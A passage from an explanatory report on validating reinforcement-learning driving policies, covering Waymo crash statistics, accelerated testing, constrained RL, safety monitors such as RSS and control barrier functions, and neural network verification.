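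The last row comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is the most independent of the three, although it also depends on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. IIHS removed duplicate and irrelevant records from the federal database, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven less, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

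Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers varies by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorted crashes into eleven types over 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The dashboard shows the same pattern at 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. The dashboard does not say which vehicle hit the other, but these crashes depend heavily on how drivers behind react, and replayed traffic represents those reactions badly.

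This record is strong evidence that far fewer people are injured in crashes involving Waymo's cars than would be if humans were driving in the same places. It is much weaker evidence about RL, because it reflects a whole system that includes lidar, detailed maps, an onboard safety check and remote staff who can advise the car, and Waymo has not said how much RL contributed to the driving policy. The record also excludes freeways, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow.

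### Adding up miles from different software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were not the work of one policy. The company has released many versions of its software over the years, and most of its safety analyses combine them. If version $i$ drove $n_i$ miles with a crash rate of $\lambda_i$, the expected rate for the combined record is

$$\bar{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

This is a fair description of the past, whatever the versions were like. Using it to predict the current version's performance also requires assuming that the current version is at least about as safe as the earlier ones were on average.

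A bad update would be slow to show up in the combined figure. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.67 per million miles. If a new version had twice that rate and drove five million miles, it would add about seven crashes to roughly 182, raising the combined rate only from 0.67 to 0.68.

Waymo defends pooling miles across releases by arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total. It also notes that safety researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to assess whether a technology has reduced crashes so far. For new releases, Waymo relies on a separate set of tests and uses the road record to check whether those tests have been working.

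The record is therefore better evidence about Waymo's release process than about any one release. The reduction in injury crashes has been stable, at 80% over the first 7.1 million miles and 82% over 127 million, though the methods changed in between. This gives some reason to trust the next version if Waymo develops and tests it the same way, but much less reason to trust a policy trained by a new method. A car that learned while in service would need new evidence after every change.

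### Making rare crashes common

Accelerated testing tries to get more information out of each mile by making danger more frequent. Importance sampling does this without distorting the estimated crash rate, using the same kind of weights that developers apply when they train on an excess of dangerous scenes. The tester draws traffic situations $x$ from a dangerous distribution $q$ instead of the natural distribution $P$, and gives each crash a weight of $P(x)/q(x)$. With $\mathbb{I}(x_i) = 1$ if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate over $n$ tests is

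$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

A crash that the tester made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Choosing $q$ is difficult because a traffic scene has many vehicles, each making a decision several times a second, and only a few combinations of decisions matter. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used RL to find those combinations. The learner controls the vehicles around the car being tested, not the car itself. Most of these vehicles drive naturally throughout, but at selected moments a selected vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability that the learner sets.

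This learner gets a reward of 0 if a test ends without a crash, and a penalty that grows with the crash's importance weight if it ends with one. A very large weight means that the tester rarely produces a crash that is relatively common in natural traffic, so a single example can change the estimate substantially. Penalising large weights trains the tester to produce each kind of crash often enough for the estimate to stabilise.

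Ordinary RL failed at a simpler version of the task, making the car crash as often as possible, because almost all the training data came from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Feng and colleagues' "dense" RL deletes those moments and joins the critical ones that remain. In that simpler task it discarded 99.3% of time steps, and the tester began to improve. When the tester gathered its training data with the same policy it was improving, the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate, so the team gathered the data with a separate, fixed policy.

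In the main experiment, a simulated car drove 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 6.3 million tests, and a reasonably precise estimate of that rate took 190 million tests, or 76 million km. With the trained traffic it crashed about once in 310 tests, and an equally precise estimate took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold rise in the crash rate because it took almost 300 weighted crashes to match the precision of about 30 natural ones. Across all experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

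They call the estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates equal what their simulated natural traffic would give. The traffic model supplies $P$ in the formula, and faster testing does not correct it. If real drivers made the most dangerous cut-ins three times as often as the model assumes, and those cut-ins caused every crash, the estimated crash rate would be a third of the true rate, however narrow its margin of error. If the model assigns zero probability to a behaviour, such as reversing down a slip road, the test will never include it. An accelerated test therefore needs the same evidence of credibility as any other simulation, and arguably more, because it depends on the rarest behaviour in the model.

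Adaptive stress testing uses RL to find the most likely way for a system to fail. The RL agent controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's path or noise in a sensor. In a typical set-up, its reward is the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. A crash that requires a one-in-a-billion sprint by a pedestrian scores −20.7, while one that requires a one-in-10,000 hard stop by the car in front scores −9.2, so the agent learns to look for likelier crashes. Engineers get a list of plausible failures to fix, but no crash rate, and an empty list may only mean that the search was poor.

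Liu and colleagues used accelerated testing to run Autoware.Universe through about 3,500 laps of simulated city streets, with background vehicles that made hostile moves at chosen moments. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

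The same study included ten track tests of a commercial car, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. Robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten tests, and because it used its own cameras, they covered perception as well as planning. But even if the researchers had drawn the cases at random, ten passes would only have ruled out failure rates above 26% for tests of this kind.

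## Can safety limits be built into the learning or placed around it?

Passing tests does not rule out failures that nobody has seen yet, so developers also try to limit what a policy can do. They can write the limit into the training problem, so that the policy learns to stay within it. They can also leave the policy unchanged and enforce the limit with a separate component between the policy and the steering and brakes.

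### Limits inside the training

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost $C$, to the ordinary decision problem. A designer might count 1 for each collision and 0 for everything else. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the task as finding the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

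$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The designer no longer has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a collision. They choose how many collisions to tolerate, and training finds the matching penalty. The usual technique is the Lagrangian method, which gives the cost a price $\lambda$ and updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the price in turn:

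$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta\left[J(\pi_\theta) - \lambda J_C(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left[J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\right]\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the step sizes. The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose the reward for the car behind the slow lorry now counts only delay. Following forever is worth −10, and overtaking is worth 0 but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash. The two options are equally good when the penalty for a crash is 10,000, so if the limit is 0.0005 crashes, the penalty will stay near 10,000. When it is lower, the car overtakes and breaks the limit, which pushes the penalty up. When it is higher, the car stays behind the lorry and the penalty falls.

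A policy that overtakes with probability 1/11 at each turn meets this limit exactly. But it eventually overtakes, so its actual chance of crashing is still 1 in 1,000, twice the limit. The gap arises because the discount factor shrinks the cost of later crashes just as it shrinks later rewards. A designer who wants to limit the actual chance of a crash should leave the cost undiscounted.

The Lagrangian method also breaks the limit while it learns. The multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety penalty, usually starts low and rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method needs crashes to find the right value. These crashes do no harm in a simulator. As the policy improves, crashes become rare and the estimate of $J_C$ becomes noisy. Large crash penalties cause the same statistical problem.

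Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Each update looks for the largest gain in reward, on condition that the estimated cost stays within $d$ and that the new policy differs from the old one by at most a set amount $\delta$. For an exact update of this kind, Achiam and colleagues proved that

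$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost in the worst state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction equals about 1,400 times $\varepsilon_C$. Even if $\varepsilon_C$ is only 0.001, the bound allows 1.4 expected collisions more than $d$. A drive that ends at its first collision can have at most one, so the bound places no limit on it. The theorem alone therefore guarantees very little for driving, although in practice CPO did much better than the bound and kept simulated walking robots within their limits.

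### What an average leaves out

A limit on expected cost can be met by a policy that causes many small harms or by one that causes a single large harm, if the total cost is the same. Suppose that over 1,000 drives one policy has 100 scrapes, each with a cost of 1, while another has one serious crash with a cost of 100. Both average 0.1 per drive, so both meet a limit of 0.1.

A chance constraint limits how often the cost of a drive may exceed some threshold $b$:

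$$\Pr(\text{cost} > b) \le \epsilon.$$

With $b = 10$ and $\epsilon$ set at 1 in 10,000, this accepts the policy with the scrapes and rejects the one with the crash. A developer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of drives, known as the conditional value at risk, which is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. Both methods focus on the bad cases, but a developer still has to observe enough of them to estimate them. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 drive in 10,000 exceeds the threshold takes about 30,000 drives in which none exceeds it.

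A worst-case constraint allows no drive to exceed the threshold. No number of sampled drives can prove that the system meets this constraint, so the developer needs a model of everything that might happen, including what other drivers might do.

These constraints shape the policy during training, but nothing in the car enforces them after release. A frozen policy may meet its cost limit in the simulator and exceed it in denser traffic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy can stay within an expected budget while producing short bursts of unsafe driving. This is the main reason for adding a check that runs in the car.

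### A monitor around the policy

A safety monitor, also called a shield or safety filter, works in three steps, many times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action or a planned path.
2. The monitor checks it against rules about what could happen next.
3. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out unchanged. If it fails, the monitor substitutes something else, such as the nearest action that passes or an emergency stop.

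A useful monitor accepts an action only if a safe action will still be available afterwards. It can't just check for an immediate collision, because a car heading for a wall five metres away at 60 km/h has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it.

When the policy picks from a short list of actions, the monitor can remove the unsafe ones before the policy chooses, which is called action masking. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a grid world with lava, where the learner sometimes slips. The software calculates the risk of every action in every position and masks actions whose risk is above a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. With either threshold, the learner collected high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. Without a mask, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

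Steering angles and accelerations vary continuously, so there is no list to mask. Engineers can use a control barrier function instead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states $x$ by a function $h$ that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. A command $u$ is acceptable if

$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

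where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Well inside the safe region, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross.

For example, let $h = D - 2v$, where $D$ is the gap to the car in front in metres and $v$ is the following car's speed in metres per second. A positive $h$ then means a gap of more than two seconds. If $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ and the car in front holds a speed of $v_f$, the inequality limits the following car's acceleration to

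$$u \le \frac{(v_f - v) + 0.5(D - 2v)}{2}.$$

A car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind one doing 20 m/s may hold its speed at a gap of 60 metres. At 56 metres it must brake at 1 m/s², and at 50 metres at 2.5 m/s². If the policy outputs a command to accelerate at 56 metres, the monitor replaces it with braking at 1 m/s², the closest permitted command. Ames and colleagues also show that if sensor noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe region, the same rule drives it back.

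However, the example fails if the traffic in front has stopped. At a gap of 50 metres, $h$ is zero, which counts as safe, but the inequality requires braking at 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. Ames and colleagues' definition excludes such a function because it requires that some available command always satisfy the inequality, and finding a function that meets this requirement is the main difficulty.

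Reachable sets are calculated from what other road users can physically do. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after two seconds and anywhere within 15 metres after five, which covers the full width of most streets. A monitor that checked the plan five seconds ahead and allowed for every such position would rarely let the car move. The monitor can instead check a short piece of the plan followed by a complete stop. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the stop already approved.

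### Deriving a safe following distance

In 2016, Mobileye's researchers argued that hard limits should sit outside the learned part of the system. A year later they published a set of such limits, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS is built from five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Nobody can promise that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

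The distance rule is based on the case where the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. Let $v_r$ be the rear car's speed and $v_f$ the front car's speed.

- During its response time $\rho$, the rear car might still be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$. It covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}}$.
- It then brakes at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until it stops, which takes at most another $(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2 / 2a_{\text{rear}}$.
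- Meanwhile the front car, braking at no more than $a_{\text{front}}$, travels at least $v_f^2 / 2a_{\text{front}}$.

The gap must cover the difference, or zero if the difference is negative:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right\}.$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 = 97.25 metres to stop and the front car needs 39.06, so the minimum gap is about 58 metres, or 2.3 seconds.

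When the gap becomes too small, RSS also requires a response. The rear car may use up its response time, and then must brake at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this works is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it equals $d_{\min}$, which is enough for the required response, so the cars reach either a safe gap or a standstill without touching. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. With several cars nearby, the monitor calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the rule for cars in the same lane and a method for turning the proved model into code that keeps the guarantee.

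The answer is very sensitive to the braking assumptions:

| Assumption changed from the example | Minimum gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 16 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 143 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 97 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming the front car can brake harder covers more real cars but makes driving very defensive. They want regulators to set the assumed values, which would make a hidden design choice public.

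The formula itself can also fail, because its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, so the cars are closest when both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes. In one example, a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches another travelling at 20 m/s. The front car starts braking at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for a response time of 0.5 seconds before braking at 8 m/s². The formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres, which would leave the cars bumper to bumper when both had stopped. But three seconds into the rear car's braking, their calculated positions would already overlap by 2.25 metres. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula requires 23.5 metres. The original proof is valid under its own assumptions, but a monitor that relied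 on it in this case would allow the crash.

### What monitors achieve in tests

The limits in RSS stay fixed until someone changes them. Tomashevskiy's monitor adjusts its own limit as it drives. It starts each episode with a budget for accumulated risk, measured by how close the car comes to other vehicles, and divides what remains by the number of steps left:

$$\tau_t = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}} \times g_t.$$

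The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. With a risk budget of 10 for 100 steps, the car may use up to 0.1 at the first step. If it has used 8 by halfway, the limit is 2/50 = 0.04, and dense traffic might halve that again. When the policy proposes an action whose predicted risk is above the limit, the monitor instead picks the action with the lowest predicted risk.

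Tomashevskiy tested the same policy with and without the monitor in four simple driving simulations and varied how much the traffic changed. The table also includes a robot-arm test from *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), which placed a monitor around vision-language-action models, the type of policy *MindDrive* uses.

| Test | Collision rate without monitor | With monitor | Task success |
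|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% | Not reported |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% | Not reported |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Robot arms near moving hazards | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% without, 61.4% with |

On average, the driving monitor cut the collision rate by 92%, from 8.22% to 0.69%. Collisions still occur because the guarantee covers only the monitor's estimate of risk and assumes that an acceptable action always exists. The figures need replication because the published tables give almost identical standard deviations for collision rates, proximity risk and distances to other vehicles, which is very unlikely for such different quantities.

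Lost performance is harder to judge. Tomashevskiy proves that the loss of return is at most $\eta\Delta_r/(1-\gamma)$ if the monitor intervenes with probability at most $\eta$ per step and each intervention changes the reward by at most $\Delta_r$. With interventions in 5% of steps, a $\Delta_r$ of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 5. The published results do not include the actual loss, which matters because a monitor can prevent many collisions by making the car drive too cautiously to merge. The robot-arm test measured a drop in success of 1.6 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to confirm a loss or to rule out one of three points.

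A monitor also needs a model of the dangers, and a new task may not have one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model while the policy trains. In most test environments, it allowed about as many violations as a shield with perfect knowledge. Some updates to the shield made the policy perform worse until the policy adapted. An adaptive limit in a car would raise a similar concern, since the policy would have to adjust to changing rules.

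*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that hard limits during training need not hold a policy back permanently, contrary to what many researchers believed. If every action passes through a filter during training, and the same filter is used when driving, the policy can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof covers only the end of a long training process. Before then, a filter can slow learning by correcting many different bad actions to the same safe one, so the policy cannot distinguish a slight mistake from a gross one. An overcautious filter also blocks good manoeuvres, which further training cannot recover.

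### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's "independent onboard validation layer" is the best-documented monitor in a driverless taxi service. It tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says it uses the layer because end-to-end networks are opaque.

Waymo calls the layer AI-based and says it draws on RL and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, whereas RSS is a short list of formulas. A learned component may well judge a complicated junction better than a formula would, but it also brings back some of the opacity that the layer is meant to guard against. Waymo does not say what RL does inside the layer. If RL only helps to search for dangerous outcomes, and fixed rules determine the final decision, an assessor could concentrate on the rules. If a trained network determines whether a path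 is acceptable, the assessor has a second network to examine.

Waymo calls the layer "independent" but does not specify whether it has its own sensors or its own perception software. A separate check that used the same perception data as the driving system would catch a bad decision, but it would miss a cyclist who was absent from that data.

### Is it enough to certify the monitor?

The RSS distance formula fits on one line, so it is far simpler than a driving network, which can have billions of parameters. If the monitor blocks every dangerous action, an authority could in principle certify the monitor and leave the policy to the developer. This arrangement has a precedent in 1980s railway signalling. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain that it is attractive partly because established safety standards have not recommended AI for safety-critical functions. Koopman and colleagues write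 that an RSS-like envelope could keep a car safe even if its other software has not been fully validated.

The arrangement would be especially useful for a policy that changes often. Unlike a record of test miles, a proof about the monitor's rule remains valid after retraining, because the rule does not refer to the policy's parameters. But the proof shows only that the car will not cause certain collisions if several conditions hold, and a certificate for the monitor is of little use without evidence that they do.

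Perception is the most important of them. The monitor calculates the safe gap from a measured distance and speed. If the sensors place a lorry at 60 metres when it is at 40, the monitor will approve a gap that is 18 metres too short. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that research on proving vehicle safety, including RSS, generally assumes that some other mechanism handles perception.

Errors shared by the policy and its monitor can undo most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such proposal in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in ten million hours. If 1% of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that also causes the monitor to miss them, one gets through about every 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

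Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who aim for no more than one death per billion hours, answer that developers can validate perception separately, using recordings, and have at least two independent subsystems detect each object. If two independent subsystems each miss something dangerous once in 31,600 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours of recordings without a dangerous miss would support that rate for each subsystem, close to the 100,000 hours Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider sufficient. But the subsystems may not fail independently, since heavy rain or an oddly shaped load can cause errors in a camera and a lidar at the same time. *Certified Control* instead proposes that the main system give the monitor evidence to check for each action, such as sensor readings that show a clear lane. Mistakes in the complex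 perception software then matter less, although the sensor readings still have to be right.

A safe action also has to exist. Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes one in every state, and RSS relies on the brakes. On a 10% downhill slope with a friction coefficient of 0.1, which is possible on ice, gravity cancels all the tyres' braking force, so no following distance is long enough. Koopman and colleagues list less extreme causes of weak braking, such as overheated brakes, worn tyres and tight bends, where the tyres need part of their grip for turning. A monitor can keep a car off an icy hill only if it detects the ice before the car gets there.

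Other road users can also break the assumptions. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops almost 8 metres earlier, and the 58-metre gap is too short in the worst case. Koopman and colleagues point out that most cars cannot brake much harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and the car behind cannot detect them.

Their remedy is to divide the operating conditions into many small regions, which they call micro operational design domains. A dry, flat road would have one set of braking values and an icy hill another, so the car does not have to drive everywhere as if on ice. This makes the monitor much more usable. The proof holds within each region, but it now also depends on the perception system identifying the region correctly.

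The last condition is that the policy itself rarely proposes dangerous actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it. If the monitor always corrects late braking and the policy is not penalized, the policy does not learn to brake earlier. A policy trained without a filter can also repeatedly propose unsafe actions, because it was never overruled during training. Either way, the monitor has to intervene more often. Suppose it misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000. If the policy makes one such proposal an hour, a dangerous action gets through every 10,000 hours on average, compared with every ten million hours if it makes one every 1,000 hours.

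Defenders reply that dependence on the filter does not matter if the filter is always on, as *Safety Filtering While Training* assumes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and uses the filter to help the policy learn. In its experiments with competing robots, the policy trains with the same filter it will have in use and learns from the consequences of each override, developing tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. But that filter relies on a learned estimate of what is safe, and Marzari and colleagues caution that learned safety certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

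A developer can measure how much the policy depends on the monitor by logging every override in simulation and on the road, and by running the policy in simulation with the monitor switched off to see how often it crashes. Retraining can change the override and crash rates even if the monitor stays the same, so an assessor would need both figures for each new version of the policy.

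## Can a trained driving policy be proved safe?

A monitor intervenes less often if the policy it checks never proposes a dangerous action. Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every situation in a defined set, including ones nobody has driven. Researchers can now produce such proofs for small networks and narrow questions. The networks in production cars are much larger, and the properties that matter most are hard to state mathematically.

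### One decision or a whole drive

Marzari and colleagues divide the field into step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification covers single decisions. An engineer specifies a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of unsafe outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, and a program called a verifier tries to establish that the network $f$ never maps one to the other:

$$f(x) \notin \mathcal{Y} \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

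For example, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain every reading a slightly noisy sensor could give when a lorry is 30 metres ahead, and $\mathcal{Y}$ might contain every command to accelerate.

Multi-step verification means proving that no drive from a permitted starting state reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. Because it covers whole drives, it also needs a model of how the car and the traffic move.

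A toy network shows the difference. Its input is the gap $g$ in metres to a stopped lorry, and its output is the braking $b$ in m/s². It has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 40-g), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 20-g), \qquad b = 0.3h_1 - 0.2h_2.$$

The network starts to brake when the gap is 40 metres. It brakes at 3 m/s² at 30 metres, 6 m/s² at 20 metres and 7 m/s² at 10 metres. Suppose the step-wise property requires braking of at least 2 m/s² whenever the gap is between 10 and 30 metres. The network has this property, but its braking does not depend on speed and can only stop a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or less when braking starts. A car travelling at 25 m/s at that point passes every step-wise check but still hits the lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

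### Bounding the output

Plotting the output is enough to check a network with a single input, but driving networks can have thousands of inputs, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and calculates bounds on each layer's values in turn. For gaps of 10 to 30 metres, $h_1$ lies between 10 and 30 and $h_2$ between 0 and 10. The braking therefore lies between 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 and 0.3 × 30 − 0.2 × 0 = 9.

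The true range is 3 to 7. The calculated range is wider because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs at a gap of 30 metres, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs at a gap of 10 metres. Its lower bound of 1 is below the required 2, so the check is inconclusive.

Splitting the input into two halves tightens the bounds:

| Gap (m) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
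| 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 | 0 to 10 | 1 to 9 |
| 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 9 |
| 20 to 30 | 10 to 20 | 0 | 3 to 6 |

The braking is at least 3 m/s² in both halves, which proves the property. Verifiers repeat this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, until every piece is settled or time runs out. The number of pieces can grow quickly, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs once produces over a million.

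A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between 10 and 30 metres, $h_2$ never rises above the straight line $15 - 0.5g$. It follows that

$$b \ge 0.3(40-g) - 0.2(15-0.5g) = 9 - 0.2g,$$

which is at least 3 over the whole range, without any splitting. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a leading verifier that combines linear bounds like this one with branch and bound. It can process tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously on a graphics processor.

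### Searching for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver looks for an input that breaks the property, in this case a gap between 10 and 30 metres at which the network brakes at less than 2 m/s². Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off, with an output of zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. In this range $h_1$ is always on, which leaves two cases:

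- If $h_2$ is on, the gap is below 20 metres and $b = 8 - 0.1g$. Braking below 2 would require a gap above 60 metres, which contradicts the case.
- If $h_2$ is off, the gap is at least 20 metres and $b = 12 - 0.3g$. Braking below 2 would require a gap above 33.3 metres, which is outside the range.

There is no counterexample, so the property holds. If the range had extended to 35 metres, the solver could have returned a gap of 34 metres as a counterexample, because the network brakes at only 1.8 m/s² there. Developers can use such cases for debugging.

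Each extra undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 32 of them allow up to 4.3 billion combinations. Solvers can often rule out most of these in bulk, but the general problem is NP-hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that helps to explain why. It turns logic puzzles into networks. The task in each puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Half of the network calculates whether the conditions hold, and the other half rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and the standard methods for these puzzles can take exponentially long.

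A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a yes or a no, given enough time. Interval propagation without splitting is sound but not complete, since it left the braking question open. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a French tool, as sound and complete for ReLU networks. Reaching an answer can take a very long time, though. On one family of small image classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

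Software that implements a sound method can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, gave one such answer and settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, and its developers had written it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Rounding can also cause errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs of the properties they verify. If a separate program could check those proofs, an assessor would not have to trust the verifier.

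### Why errors grow over a drive

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a network alone from verifying one that controls a physical system, such as a car. In the second case, closed-loop reachability combines the network with a model of the car's motion. It calculates every state the car could be in after one step, uses that set as the starting point for the next step, and repeats.

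Suppose a car with the toy network is travelling at 10 m/s, is between 30 and 32 metres from the lorry, and updates its braking once a second.

| Time | True range of gaps (m) | Range from interval bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 to 32.0 | 30.0 to 32.0 |
| 1 second | 21.5 to 23.2 | 21.2 to 23.5 |
| 2 seconds | 17.3 to 18.1 | 16.1 to 19.3 |

The true range narrows because the network brakes harder when the car is closer. The calculated range widens because interval bounds combine the shortest gap with the gentlest braking, and the next step starts from that exaggerated range. After two seconds, the calculated range is nearly four times as wide as the true one. If the error keeps growing, the calculated range will eventually include a collision that cannot happen, and the proof will fail even though the car is safe. Tighter bounds and more splitting slow the growth, but Marzari and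 colleagues say the results still become more conservative as the time horizon lengthens.

Some traffic rules concern the order of events. Engineers can write them in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as $G$ ("at all times") and $U$ ("until"). The rule that a car facing a red light must not enter the junction until the light turns green becomes

$$G\,\big(\text{red} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{enter}\ \,U\ \,\text{green})\big).$$

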